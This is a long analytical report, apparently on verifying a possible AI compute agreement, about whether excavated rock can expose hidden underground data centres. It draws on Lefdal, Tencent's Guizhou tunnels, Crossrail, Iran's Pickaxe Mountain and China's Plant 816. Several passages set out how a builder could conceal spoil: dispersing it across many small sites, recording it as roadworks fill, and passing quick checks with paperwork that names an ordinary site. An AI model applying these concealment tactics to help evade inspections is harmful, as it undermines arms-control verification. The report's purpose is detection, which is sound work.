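At Lefdal, on Norway's west coast, miners had done most of the digging before the data centre was built. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* describes 120,000 square metres of existing space in underground chambers. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) places the site 700 m inside a mountain, in a former mine for olivine, a green mineral. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* lists 75 chambers on six levels, connected by a spiral road 1,300 m long, 14 m wide and 8.5 m high.

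There seems to be no published figure for the additional rock removed during the conversion. The volume was probably small compared with the space the miners left. If the chambers are as high as the road, they have a volume of just over one million cubic metres, almost exactly that of the example cavern. A builder who used them would avoid producing about 100,000 truckloads of spoil. The road alone has a volume of 155,000 cubic metres, three times that of the hidden hall.

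The builders may have had to widen entrances or cut routes for the pipes that carry seawater for cooling. A generous allowance for this work is a kilometre of new passage with a cross-section of 20 square metres, which would yield 20,000 bank cubic metres of rock, or about 2,000 truckloads. That is 2 per cent of the estimated volume of the chambers, and a mine operator could easily pass it off as waste from maintenance.

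Growth since then has not necessarily required more digging. In ZDNet's *The abandoned mine that's being transformed into a datacenter*, the technology manager expected the first stage to use only one level of the mine. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports that the data halls are still expanding and that power supply limits them more than space does. The operator can therefore add computers for years by fitting out existing chambers.

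DCD's *An update on progress at Lefdal mine in Norway* gives a planned capacity of 200 MW or more. That could power about 130,000 H100s at 1.5 kW each, including each chip's share of the power for servers and cooling. This is above the size that Scher and colleagues considered hard to hide, but spoil would provide little evidence at a site like Lefdal, so an inspector would have to detect the chips from their power supply, cooling water or deliveries.

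### Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou

Tencent's Qixing data centre is in Gui'an New Area, near the city of Guiyang. Vertiv, which supplied equipment for it, says the site covers about 770 mu (51 hectares) and has more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels. It lists concealment among the site's features, because the core equipment is inside the hills and normally runs without on-site staff. The tunnels also meet a high civil-defence standard.

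Baxtel's *Tencent* describes the 30,000 square metres as computing space in natural caves. That is doubtful, because the project was the only winner in the tunnel category of a national engineering prize and a transport planning institute designed it, according to the Guiyang government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024). The builders may have used some natural openings, but they must have dug a good deal.

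No figure for the spoil appears to be public. If the tunnels have an average height of 10 m, their volume is about 300,000 cubic metres. The rock would then weigh 810,000 tonnes, slightly more than the rock excavated for DUNE, and fill 30,000 trucks. Average heights of 6 to 15 m would give volumes of 180,000 to 450,000 cubic metres, so an inspector would need to get inside or see the drawings to narrow the estimate.

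The builders might have been able to keep all of that rock on site. Compacted, 300,000 bank cubic metres would make about 390,000 cubic metres of fill, enough to raise the whole site by 76 cm or a quarter of it by 3 m. Level ground is useful in hilly country, and Tencent has far more buildings outside the tunnels than inside. By Baxtel's figures, the tunnels hold only 50,000 of the 300,000 servers the complex can take. As at Lobs Hole in Australia, the filled ground could look like an ordinary building site.

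Builders in Guizhou have to submit plans for controlling soil erosion, and reviews of those plans can include the volumes an inspector would want. PowerChina Guiyang Engineering's *关于报送《研祥工业互联网大数据中心（一期）水土保持方案报告书技术评审意见》的函* (2025) covers another data centre in Gui'an, a surface site of 6.5 hectares. Its builders excavated only 10,100 cubic metres and brought in 131,900 cubic metres of fill from a road project, which the review identifies by name and approval number. An inspector could check whether the road's own plan shows the same amount leaving. This matters because rock from the hidden hall could be recorded as roadworks fill, and it would make up no more than half of that volume.

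Such records can appear long after work starts. The Guiyang government's *《贵阳大数据科创城多边超算基地水土保持方案报告书》技术评审意见* concerns a supercomputing base where work started in March 2023. The city's water authority did not order the developer to get its erosion plan approved until January 2025. The project involved excavating 187,600 cubic metres of earth and rock, nearly four times the volume of the hidden hall, from a 1.7-hectare site. Ordinary surface construction can therefore provide plenty of cover for underground work nearby.

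### Choosing which mines to inspect

Working mines hide excavated rock even better. Homestake planned to remove 60 million tonnes from the Open Cut between 1985 and 2000, an average of 4 million tonnes a year. At that rate, removing as much rock as the hidden hall produces would take 12 days. Mines also have their own heaps of waste rock. Two of the three peaks described on the historical marker beside the Open Cut are heaps that the mining company reshaped. Without the marker, a visitor might take all three for natural hills.

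Rock type can sometimes distinguish new spoil from old. Heise reports that the Poorman formation at Homestake contains about 12 times as much uranium and 32 times as much thorium as the Yates amphibolite. An inspector could measure the radioactivity of fresh rock in a heap to check whether it matched the formation the operator claimed to be mining. The test would not reveal a secret hall in the same formation as the declared work.

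Governments and companies usually have records of mines, which is a disadvantage for a secretive builder. The U.S. Department of Energy's comparison of eight possible sites for DUNE shows how planners can use such records. Six of the sites were existing mines or underground facilities, and the comparison lists the rock type, depth and access for each. An inspector could draw up a similar list for a whole country and start with the mines that would best suit a data centre.

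Access would be one of the first things to check. At Sanford, everything had to go down the shaft in a cage that carried 2.7 tonnes, and the trip to a work site took 15 to 20 minutes. Lefdal's road is wide enough for lorries carrying shipping containers to pass each other. Only one of the six existing sites on the American list, a limestone mine in Virginia, had horizontal access. The design report for DUNE allowed for removing at most 2.5 MW of heat through the mine's ventilation, while 10,000 H100s alone produce about 7 MW. A deep mine could still house a large data centre, but its builder would need a much bigger cooling system and more time to bring equipment down.

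Such a list would leave out forgotten mines, and it would not have led anyone to Tencent's tunnels unless the tunnels were in an old mine. Spoil is a useful clue to new tunnels, but there may be almost none to find at a mine like Lefdal, so an inspector would have to go inside to see what the halls contain.

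## Crossrail: spoil dispersed by rail and ship

The Crossrail project dug 42 km of railway tunnel and ten new stations for London's Elizabeth line. It had no empty mine to fill and no room in the city for a heap, so it sent the spoil to landfills, old quarries, farmland and a nature reserve across south-east England. London Reconnections' *The End of the Earth* describes such dispersal as normal for clean spoil on most projects. Crossrail was unusual in planning to send most of its spoil to one place, Wallasea Island on the Essex coast.

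### Clay instead of rock

Davis and Mellings (2015), in *The transport and beneficial re-use of Crossrail excavated material*, describe spoil that was mostly clay, with smaller amounts of sand and chalk. By the general figures given earlier, compacted clay takes up 0.90 to 1.05 times its bank volume, so a million cubic metres of clay fill would have come from a hole of 0.95 to 1.11 million cubic metres. The range for granite is wider, at 0.70 to 0.91 million. An inspector can therefore estimate the size of a hole in clay more closely, provided that rollers have compacted the fill.

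Weight, however, is less reliable for clay than for rock. Most of Crossrail's boring machines injected foam to soften the clay, and its water content rose from 20–30 per cent of the dry weight to 30–40 per cent. An increase from 25 to 35 per cent makes clay 8 per cent heavier, so about 74,000 of every million tonnes weighed would be added water. A hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres dug in clay would produce not much more than that, 100,000 tonnes at an assumed 2 tonnes per cubic metre, so an inspector would need moisture tests as well as weights.

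The foam also made the clay harder to handle. A witness quoted in UK Parliament's *Select Committee on the Crossrail Bill Minutes of Evidence* compared freshly dug London Clay to rock. Clay from the stations and shafts stayed stiff, but the boring machines turned it into a paste with roughly a tenth of its original strength.

Clay cannot be crushed into aggregate, so Crossrail could not sell its spoil to concrete makers as AlpTransit did with its granite. But compacted clay lets little water through, which makes it useful for lining and capping landfills. A hall inside a mountain would produce rock, so an inspector can learn more from Crossrail's routes and records than from its clay.

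### Eight million tonnes and ten main sites

Published figures for Crossrail's total spoil differ. *Excavated Materials Story* (Mellings and Limna, 2017) gives more than 7 million tonnes, while Crossrail's *Sustainability Summary 2018* (2018) gives 8 million. Transport for London's *Crossrail Baseline Evaluation* (2022) gives more than 8 million, but its yearly figures add up to only 6.15 million.

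The gap between the two totals probably comes from the early years. Crossrail (2015) reported 7.3 million tonnes by March 2015, but the yearly figures up to then add up to only 5.6 million. Adding the next two years' amounts to 7.3 million gives 7.8 million, so the higher total is about right. The 1.7 million tonnes missing from the yearly figures are equal to the clay from 17 hidden halls.

Less than half of the spoil came from the bored tunnels. A bore 7.1 m wide and 42 km long produces 1.7 million cubic metres, or about 3.3 million tonnes. The rest came from stations, shafts and portals, where a surplus would be harder to spot, as in the caverns at Snowy 2.0.

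Crossrail's summary names the ten sites that took most of the spoil, and Mellings and Limna describe what several of them received.

| Site | Spoil it received | What the spoil made |
|---|---|---|
| Wallasea Island | Mostly clay, over 3 million tonnes | Tidal marsh and lagoons |
| Goshems Farm | Wet clay and sand, by barge | Pasture |
| Ingrebourne | Early spoil, then wet clay and sand, by lorry | Golf course |
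| Fairlop Quarry | Early spoil and loads unsuitable for Wallasea | Farmland and wildlife habitat |
| Pitsea landfill | Chalk, by road | Meadow in a nature reserve |
| Kingsnorth | Chalk | Raised ground for a commercial park |
| Calvert landfill | Spoil from the eastern tunnels, by train | Restored landfill |
| Rainham and Ockendon landfills | – | Restored landfill |
| East Tilbury Quarry | – | Wetland reserve |

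Dispersal on this scale still leaves large deposits. The summary gives a tonnage only for Wallasea, but if the other nine sites took all of the remaining 5 million tonnes, they averaged about 560,000 tonnes each, more than five times the clay from the hidden hall.

The summary also reports that rail and water carried 80 per cent of the spoil, against a target of 85. Mellings and Limna explain that this is a share of tonne-kilometres (weight multiplied by distance), so long sea voyages count heavily. Shipping 3 million tonnes about 120 km to Wallasea makes 360 million tonne-kilometres. If lorries had taken the other 5 million tonnes an average of 18 km, ships would still have accounted for 80 per cent of the tonne-kilometres while carrying only 38 per cent of the weight. That is an extreme case, because trains and barges carried some of the 5 million tonnes. But an inspector who took the 80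 per cent as a share of tonnes could badly underestimate the lorry traffic.

### One load's journey to Wallasea

Clay from the western tunnels travelled by conveyor from the boring machine to the surface near Paddington, where a hopper dropped it into railway wagons. GB Railfreight ran the trains, which had 22 wagons each (GB Railfreight, 2013) and went round west and south London to Northfleet, on the Thames in Kent. A later service from Willesden, in north-west London, took just under two hours, according to the times in another company release (GB Railfreight, 2013).

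Northfleet could store a year's spoil. A second transfer site, at Barking in east London, received clay by lorry from stations and shafts and could store two months' worth. Most tunnelling and station sites had space for only about three days' spoil. The large stockpiles were beside the river, and an inspector watching one of the tunnelling or station sites would have seen only a small pile that never grew.

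Before loading a ship, staff had to check that the clay was dry and strong enough. The ships had flat-bottomed holds, where soft clay could slump to one side in rough water and make the ship unstable. Much of the spoil from the eastern tunnels failed this check because it contained wet sand and behaved almost like a liquid. Barges with V-shaped holds could carry it safely but could not legally go out to sea, so they took it to Goshems Farm's riverside site instead. Wallasea also could not accept chalk. These limits helped cut Wallasea's share from a planned 4.6 million tonnes to just over 3 million.

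At Wallasea, ships unloaded at a 180 m floating jetty that could handle two at once and up to 10,000 tonnes a day. An 800 m conveyor took the clay ashore, and trucks spread it around the site. In late 2012 the conveyor kept jamming because the clay had stuck together in large lumps during the voyage. Workers altered the machinery and mixed in looser material from Barking.

Before the project, Wallasea was farmland below sea level, protected by ageing walls. In 2008, Crossrail and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) agreed to reshape 165 hectares of it (Landers, 2022). Three million tonnes of clay, at 2 tonnes per cubic metre, would cover that area to an average depth of only 0.9 m. After the reshaping, the builders bulldozed 300 m of sea wall and let the tide flood 115 hectares.

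Satellite images would easily show fields turning into marsh, but not where the clay came from. A sample of the clay might not show its origin either, because London Clay occurs naturally on the island. The permit allowed small lumps of sprayed concrete and the steel, plastic or glass fibres that reinforce it. Finding these in a borehole would be good evidence of tunnelling, but would not identify the tunnel.

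### Trains, ships and lorries

Crossrail (2013) reported that more than 860 trains had moved a million tonnes in 15 months, an average of about 1,160 tonnes each. They moved about 2,200 tonnes a day, less than a third of the 7,000 tonnes that Construction UK gives as the planned peak. As with the conveyor at Sanford, the capacity of the equipment would have been a poor guide to the rate of digging.

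ITV News' *Millions of tonnes of excavated Crossrail clay creates RSPB sanctuary in Essex* (2022) gives 1,528 shipments to Wallasea, an average of 1,960 tonnes each. This is close to the 1,900 tonnes that Crossrail reported for the first ship from Northfleet. Rail Technology Magazine's *Crossrail spoil put to good use at RSPB reserve* gives 2,400 shipments, which would average only 1,250 tonnes each, but that count may include barges to other sites. By the lower count, the average ship carried as much as 98 lorries loaded with 20 tonnes each.

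The Institution of Civil Engineers' case study *Wallasea Island Wild Coast project* puts the lorry journeys avoided at 150,000. This assumes 20 tonnes a lorry, and 27-tonne loads would reduce the figure to 111,000. On HS2, a later London project, moving a million tonnes by rail replaced 110,000 lorry movements, according to Skanska's *HS2’s London Logistics Hub celebrates transporting one million tonnes of spoil* (2023). If that figure counts trips in both directions, each lorry would have carried about 18 tonnes, and at that rate Wallasea's spoil would have needed 165,000 journeys.

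All these estimates are too high, because the clay that passed through Barking had already travelled there by lorry, and ships only shortened those journeys. ITV News reports that most of Wallasea's spoil went by rail to Kent first, so trains carried at least 1.5 million tonnes, or 75,000 lorryloads of 20 tonnes. Crossrail therefore probably avoided between 75,000 and 150,000 lorry journeys.

This system needed its own construction works. According to RailUK, Northfleet required a 2.25 km rail link and 4.75 km of new track in total. The contract for the jetty and conveyor at Wallasea began in January 2011, 16 months before the first main tunnel drive. These works, too, were visible before most of the spoil appeared, but they were tens of kilometres from the digging.

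### The paper trail

Every load left records with several organisations. Contractors first had to classify their spoil on a form that described its origin and properties, and retest it as digging continued. Staff checked it again at loading and on arrival. Natural London soils contain selenium and sulphate, so Crossrail also kept a database of what water dissolves from these soils to help distinguish them from industrial contamination. An inspector could use such a database to test whether spoil matched its declared origin.

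A waste transfer note then accompanied each load, describing the waste and identifying who handed it over and who received it. English law requires a separate consignment note for hazardous waste. Trains from the western tunnels also carried a sheet declaring the type and volume of spoil, and the contractor at Wallasea returned a copy of each transfer note to Northfleet. Weighbridges recorded tonnes, and software tracked every lorry journey. Crossrail has published lorry movements by date and material for a sample of its sites.

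Contractors entered each movement of spoil in a central database, which they had to update every four weeks (Paris, Myatt and de Silva, 2017, *Crossrail project*). Receiving sites needed environmental permits, and Wallasea's allowed no more spoil than its design required. Operators of permitted waste sites in England must report the quantity, type and origin of what they receive to the Environment Agency, which compiles a national dataset (Havering Council). An inspector could compare these reports with the contractors' entries and look for spoil recorded in only one of them.

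Mellings and Limna found that gate staff left transfer notes incomplete and untrained administrators misclassified waste. Contractors recorded the Barking site under several names, and some reported tonnes while others reported cubic metres. Staff at Barking caught loads containing steel bars and gloves, but ICE reports that they processed each lorry within three minutes. Checks that quick could detect the wrong material more easily than a false origin, so spoil from a hidden hall could pass if its paperwork named an ordinary building site.

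Outsiders can sometimes identify spoil without any of these documents. In June 2013 a railway enthusiast saw an unfamiliar freight train and looked it up on a public website, which showed it running from Willesden to Calvert. Another user on the forum thread *New freight train* (2013) identified its cargo as Crossrail spoil.

### One site, ten or a hundred

One million cubic metres of compacted rock, placed 2 m deep, covers 50 hectares in total, whether on one site or several. If the placed rock takes up 1.3 times the volume it had in the ground, it weighs 2.1 million tonnes and makes 77,000 lorry loads of 27 tonnes.

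| Receiving sites | Area of each | Loads to each | Loads a day to each, over 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ha | 77,000 | 128 |
| 10 | 5 ha | 7,700 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.5 ha | 770 | 1.3 |

A 50-hectare fill is hard to explain without a large project nearby, but a half-hectare fill could be a farmer's yard or a car park, and one or two lorries a day would attract little attention. An inspector who found one of the hundred sites would have only 1 per cent of the rock and no obvious reason to look for the rest. Rock type might connect the sites, since finding the same fresh gneiss at dozens of places in clay country is unlikely to be a coincidence.

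But the same 77,000 loads still have to leave the tunnel, and the builder needs a hundred landowners or site managers to accept them. If each site independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the scheme, the overall chance of exposure would be 10 per cent with ten sites and 63 per cent with a hundred. The true chance is unknown, and a state that owned the land and employed the drivers could make it much smaller. Crossrail's central section involved more than 170 contracts, and the project trained nearly 10,000 lorry drivers. Any driver who carried spoil could say where it came from and where it went, which might never be clear from the deposit itself.

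A builder could avoid creating new disposal sites by adding spoil to a project that already needs it. Wallasea's design had room for over a million tonnes more than Crossrail delivered. The clay from the hidden hall would have raised the site's 165 hectares by just 3 cm.

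## Sites built in secret: Iran's Pickaxe Mountain and China's Plant 816

Analysts who study a secret tunnel rarely have records like those of Crossrail's contractors, who weighed their spoil and recorded where each load went, so they must work mainly from what they can see of the rock. At Pickaxe Mountain in central Iran, they have followed the work by satellite almost since digging began in 2020, but they still do not know what the tunnels are for. At Plant 816, in the Chinese municipality of Chongqing, army engineers dug out about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock for a nuclear complex that China kept secret for more than thirty years. Published accounts leave out where the rock went.

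### Three mounds in the desert

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La in Farsi, is about 2 km south of the Natanz nuclear complex. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz using centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that concentrate the form of the metal that reactors and bombs need. In July 2020 an explosion damaged the centrifuge assembly workshop there. Iran called it sabotage and announced months later that it would build a better-protected workshop underground, according to *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani, 2026).

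Outside analysts therefore knew roughly where to look without needing spoil to guide them. In October 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported on construction in the mountains near Natanz. By January 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian could identify the tunnel entrances with certainty from new high-resolution images (*Update on Natanz*, 2021).

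Analysts could then judge the scale of the work from the heaps. *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes two large mounds to the west and one to the east. The mountain also had two tunnel entrances on each side, each about 6 m wide and 8 m high. *Natanz Spoil Piles*, a web page linked to the same analysis, shows how far the heaps spread in three years. The rock lay in open desert, with no trees to hide it.

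Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told the Associated Press that the facility was probably 80 to 100 m underground. In *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) thought it could have much more floor space than the workshop it was meant to replace.

As at the Sanford laboratory, even an exact measurement of the excavated rock could not show whether it came from a hidden hall or from extra tunnel. A kilometre of tunnel with the same cross-section as the entrances would yield up to 48,000 bank cubic metres, almost as much as the 50,000 from the example hall.

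Changes in the heaps can show what stage the work has reached. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, noticed that the eastern heap had shifted and thought workers had probably used some of the rock to cover a structure extending out from one of the entrances. Construction materials lay on part of the heap, which suggested that the crews were finishing the tunnels and not digging many more. By November workers had also put more rock over a western entrance (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*).

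### Six years of radar

In September 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, which covered the site's whole history and combined three kinds of images.

| Images | Period | What CSIS used them for |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | 2020–2026 | Finding changes in how strongly the ground reflected radar |
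| Sentinel-2 optical, 10 m resolution | 2020–2026 | Tracking how much bare soil was exposed |
| High-resolution images from Airbus and Satellogic | 9 July and 9 August 2026 | Identifying what had changed on the ground |

Sentinel-1 carries synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. In its images, undisturbed desert looks dark, while buildings, walls and graded roads usually look bright. Analysts compare images from different dates and mark where the brightness has changed. These changes often aren't enough to identify what happened. Very smooth concrete, for example, can reflect the radar away from the satellite and look dark, so CSIS needed ordinary images to confirm that workers had paved the roads.

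The study divides the work into three phases. Heavy construction lasted until April 2024, and road building probably exposed much of the new bare soil during that phase. Less changed from then until January 2026, apart from some activity in late 2025. After that, the radar signal rose along every road at once while the amount of bare soil fell, which CSIS attributed to traffic and hard surfaces on ground already cleared. It found more road activity in 2026 than at any time before, but no change at the neighboring Natanz complex.

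The high-resolution images showed new concrete on the roads and around the entrances. They also showed that workers had flattened some of the spoil and removed some. CSIS concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging to building inside the tunnels, since builders often clear spoil at that stage.

The shrinking heaps are weaker evidence for this than the paving. A heap can shrink while digging continues if lorries remove rock as fast as it leaves the tunnel, and those lorries would add to the traffic on the roads. A fall in bare soil shows only that workers were exposing less ground outside. Counting loaded lorries at the entrances would be a better test, but would require frequent high-resolution images or somebody on the ground.

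Analysts had already disagreed about the pace of work in 2025. CSIS reported faster excavation between June and September, after the United States and Israel bombed other Iranian nuclear sites. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) describes a Washington Post and PBS Frontline investigation that also found increased construction and evidence of continued tunnelling. Albright and colleagues looked at the same months and saw no acceleration. An inspector would need to agree in advance on how to measure activity, because experienced analysts can look at similar images and disagree about whether work has sped up.

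CSIS also considered a reported Israeli intelligence claim that Iran had moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into the mountain in autumn 2025, but could not confirm or refute it from the images. CSIS doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium, because construction was still under way, security inside the perimeter had not increased and the only vehicles it saw were for construction. Centrifuges could still be stored there before the site is ready to run them.

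### Where the removed rock went

CSIS does not say where the rock went, and some of it may have stayed on the site. Workers had already used rock to cover two of the entrances, and they may have used more as a firm base for the new roads. The mountain is granite, which the builders at the Gotthard crushed for concrete, so Iran may have done the same.

Roads would use little of the rock. A kilometre of road 8 m wide with a base half a metre thick takes 4,000 cubic metres of compacted rock. Ten kilometres would take 40,000, less than two thirds of the 65,000 cubic metres of fill the hidden hall would produce. If the heaps lost much more than that, Iran must have used the rock for something else or moved it elsewhere. An inspector could then look for new fill nearby.

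Flattening a heap can make it look as though rock has been removed. If rollers compact the rock from 1.5 or 1.7 times its bank volume to 1.3 times, the heap shrinks by 13 to 24 per cent even though no rock has left. An inspector would have to measure a larger loss, or see rock leaving, to show that workers had removed rock.

However, Iran cannot erase existing images. They record the growth of the heaps over their first three years, and CSIS could compare the site in July 2026 with its condition in September 2025. Such images show the outline of each heap better than its height, unless someone also made height maps at the right times. They also give only a minimum for the amount of rock excavated, because rock that workers used or took away between two images may never have appeared in a heap.

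The archive may have gaps at important moments. On 21 July 2026 US President Donald Trump threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS wrote that no commercial optical images taken after Trump's statements were available when it published, although its study used one from 9 August. The gap was only partial, but an inspector who relied on commercial companies might lose access to new images in a crisis. The Sentinel satellites are a useful backup because they belong to Europe's public Copernicus programme. At their 10 m resolution, each entrance is narrower than one pixel, but the loose rock from the hidden hall would cover about 80 pixels if piled 10 m deep.

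### A new dig at Behjatabad

There has been little public news of Pickaxe Mountain since September. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reported that the United States had apparently not carried out the threatened strike. On 26 November Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Work may have slowed since August, or Trump may have been talking about something other than construction.

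Analysts have also reported a dig near Behjatabad, halfway between Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) dates the start of construction to January 2026, while the Institute for Science and International Security saw the first visible work in December 2025. Lair credits a Twitter user with finding the site. The analyses appeared in November 2026, ten or eleven months after work began.

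Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, had been photographing the area every day at a resolution of 3 m, and Lair later turned those images into a film of the construction. A lack of images therefore did not cause the delay in public reporting, though intelligence agencies may have noticed the dig much sooner. An image archive is of little use until someone knows where to look, so an inspectorate that wanted to find a hidden data centre early would need people or software to search the whole country regularly.

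At Behjatabad, Iran began tunnelling into the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months. Rock from the abandoned entrances was red or burgundy, while the entrances still in use produced grey and gold rock. Lair took the difference as a sign that the western rock may have been unsuitable for tunnelling. An inspector could also use colour to link a heap to a particular entrance, as long as the builder did not mix or cover the spoil.

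Lair thinks the site is probably a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases. Greater confidence would require seeing the buildings that such bases normally have, including garages and halls for checking missiles. The Institute for Science and International Security did not rule out a nuclear purpose. By 24 November it could see at least four active entrances, security checkpoints and what was probably an explosives store, but either a missile base or a nuclear site could have these.

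### What the tunnels are for

A tunnel's purpose can remain unknown long after the tunnel is found. In 2007, the Institute for Science and International Security first revealed an older, smaller tunnel complex beside Pickaxe Mountain, according to its *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*. Iran has never explained what the complex is for. It seemed dormant for more than a decade before work resumed around 2020. In 2025, crews buried its entrances under concrete, soil and rock. The Institute could not tell whether the aim was to protect the tunnels from attack, lock something inside or keep inspectors out.

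Iran said the newer tunnels were for a centrifuge workshop, but CSIS considers three uses likely: that workshop, an enrichment plant or laboratories for nuclear weapons work. All three would need halls, and the excavated rock would look the same whichever Iran built. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images could not establish what was happening there and called for international inspectors to visit, but Iran has never let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inside.

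Inspectors can see a dig without knowing its purpose, and this affects which rules they can check. In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran agreed with the United States to maintain the "status quo" in its nuclear programme. CSIS's images showed construction continuing at a high rate while the memorandum applied. Whether this broke the agreement depended on what the tunnels were for and whether "status quo" covered building work. A ban on excavation at named sites would have been much easier to check from space. An agreement on AI could require states to report all large underground works, so that an unreported dig would be a violation even if nobody could prove it was for a data centre.

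Such a rule would also cover mines, railways and military bases, which states may be unwilling to report. States might accept a narrower rule that requires an explanation, and perhaps a visit, when inspectors find a dig above a certain size. Inspectors would have to choose that size carefully, because a limit of 100,000 bank cubic metres, for example, would miss the hidden hall.

Equipment outside a tunnel is often better evidence of its use than the rock that came out. At the bombed Natanz complex, workers had scattered at least 19 chillers (cooling machines) around the site. Albright and colleagues concluded that the underground halls needed no cooling and so were not running. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so working chillers and a large power supply beside a fresh heap of rock would be a much stronger reason to ask for a visit than the heap alone. But an enrichment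 plant also needs power and cooling, so an inspector would still have to go inside to tell which it was.

### Plant 816 and its missing spoil

China approved Plant 816 in 1966, when its leaders feared a major war and were moving important industries inland. The International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes a requirement that new nuclear plants be "near mountains, scattered and concealed". China chose Jinzi Mountain, beside the Wu River in Fuling, now a district of Chongqing. The plant's underground reactors were to produce plutonium for nuclear weapons. Construction began in 1967 and stopped in 1984, before the plant had operated.

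The Open Source Center's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), a US government summary of Chinese television reports, gives the volume of excavated rock as 1.51 million cubic metres. Lin (2015) gives the same figure and adds that the rock could make a wall a metre high, a metre thick and 1,500 km long. Wang (2021), in *走进“816”重温时代记忆*, repeats the wall comparison but not the volume. A wall of that size would contain 1.5 million cubic metres of rock, so these accounts probably all rely on a single original figure.

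None of them specifies whether that figure is a bank or a loose volume. If it is loose, the hole was only 0.9 to 1.0 million bank cubic metres, and the plant is similar in size to the example cavern. If it is a bank volume, the plant is half as large again.

The plant's dimensions do not show whether 1.51 million cubic metres is the bank volume. If it is, the 21 km of tunnels and passages given in the Open Source Center's summary would have an average cross-section of 72 square metres. That is possible, since one of the entrances is nearly 7 m wide and 12 to 13 m high. But the smaller volumes would give an average of 42 to 48 square metres, which is also plausible, and the plant's 18 large chambers add an unknown amount. Wang gives a total length of 25 km. At 72 square metres, the extra 4 km would add 288,000 cubic metres, the volume of nearly six hidden halls. The public figures are therefore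 too imprecise to rule out another room, even though the government has opened the site to tourists.

According to the same television report, more than 20,000 soldiers dug around the clock for eight years. If they removed all the rock in that time, they moved between 820 and 1,400 tonnes a day, depending on which volume is correct. That would be 30 to 52 loads a day for modern 27-tonne lorries. DUNE's conveyor in South Dakota averaged 740 tonnes a day.

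Neither the Chinese newspaper accounts nor the site managers quoted in them name a disposal site for the rock. At a placed-to-bank ratio of 1.3, it would cover 12 to 20 hectares to a depth of 10 m. The builders may have used some of it in concrete and some to level ground for the workers' town and factories, and they may have tipped the rest into the nearby Wu River. These are all guesses, and the river's closeness is not evidence that rock was tipped there.

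Old maps or satellite photographs might still reveal where the rock went, if they show terraces or an altered riverbank. Boreholes could test whether any suspiciously flat ground near the 19 original openings consists of broken rock from the mountain. The builders' records would be more useful, if they survive and China has released them. Until someone does this work, we know how much rock the secret project at Plant 816 produced, but not which disposal method kept it hidden.

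### Who knew about Plant 816

China took considerable care to hide the project. A veteran told Wang that the nearby town of Baitao did not appear on maps. According to the site's manager, quoted by Lin, a 150 m chimney ventilated the tunnels and released smoke to screen the work from above. The smoke could have blocked a camera's view for a time, but any heap of rock would still have been there when it cleared, and the chimney was conspicuous. The weather probably helped more, because Fuling is misty and rainy for most of the year.

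More than 60,000 people worked on Plant 816, yet a local driver told Zheng (*The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing’s Mountains*, 2022) that even nearby residents like him knew nothing about it until the government revealed it in 2002. At Crossrail, thousands of drivers and many separate companies could have exposed a false record, but a state that uses soldiers, controls the press and punishes leaks may be able to employ a very large workforce without outsiders learning what it is building.

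The plant's secrecy ended in stages. Wen, in *World's largest underground nuclear plant in China's Chongqing*, also dates the declassification to 2002, but Lin and the television reports put it in April 2003. Part of the site opened to Chinese tourists in 2010 and to foreign visitors in 2016. Podvig (2010) wrote that the plant had not appeared publicly before April 2010, and that outsiders had previously known of only two Chinese plutonium production sites. By then, the plant had been declassified for at least seven years. Foreign specialists evidently missed information that people in Chongqing already had, so an inspectorate would benefit from staff who read local newspapers.

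Podvig's statement concerns the public record, and American or Soviet intelligence agencies may have known about the plant much earlier. The Open Source Center's summary shows that a US government office was following Chinese television reports on the plant in 2010, but such an office would have done so whether or not the rest of the government already knew about the plant. Proof that an agency knew earlier would have to come from a declassified intelligence report or an old photograph with the site marked on it.

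American satellites were photographing other secret Chinese plants at the time. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes a 1968 image of a uranium enrichment plant under construction. The image showed support buildings, a substation and the foundations of two large halls, although film damage obscured an important area. The next image came six years later. At Plant 816 the main halls were inside the mountain, so analysts would have had to notice the entrances, the workers' camp or the spoil. A gap that long would have given the builders time to tip the spoil, level it and build on it.

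### The cases nobody has found

Neither Pickaxe Mountain, where spoil looks like an excellent clue, nor Plant 816, where it looks useless, is a reliable guide to its value in general. Outsiders know about most secret tunnels because somebody found them, and tunnels with large visible heaps are probably easier to find. A list of known cases will therefore tend to exaggerate how often spoil gives a site away.

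Known cases cannot show how often spoil helps expose secret tunnels, because nobody knows how many tunnels remain undiscovered. Suppose analysts know of 20 secret tunnels and spoil helped them find 15. If another 80 remain undiscovered, spoil has helped expose 15 out of 100. If only five remain, it has helped expose 15 out of 25.

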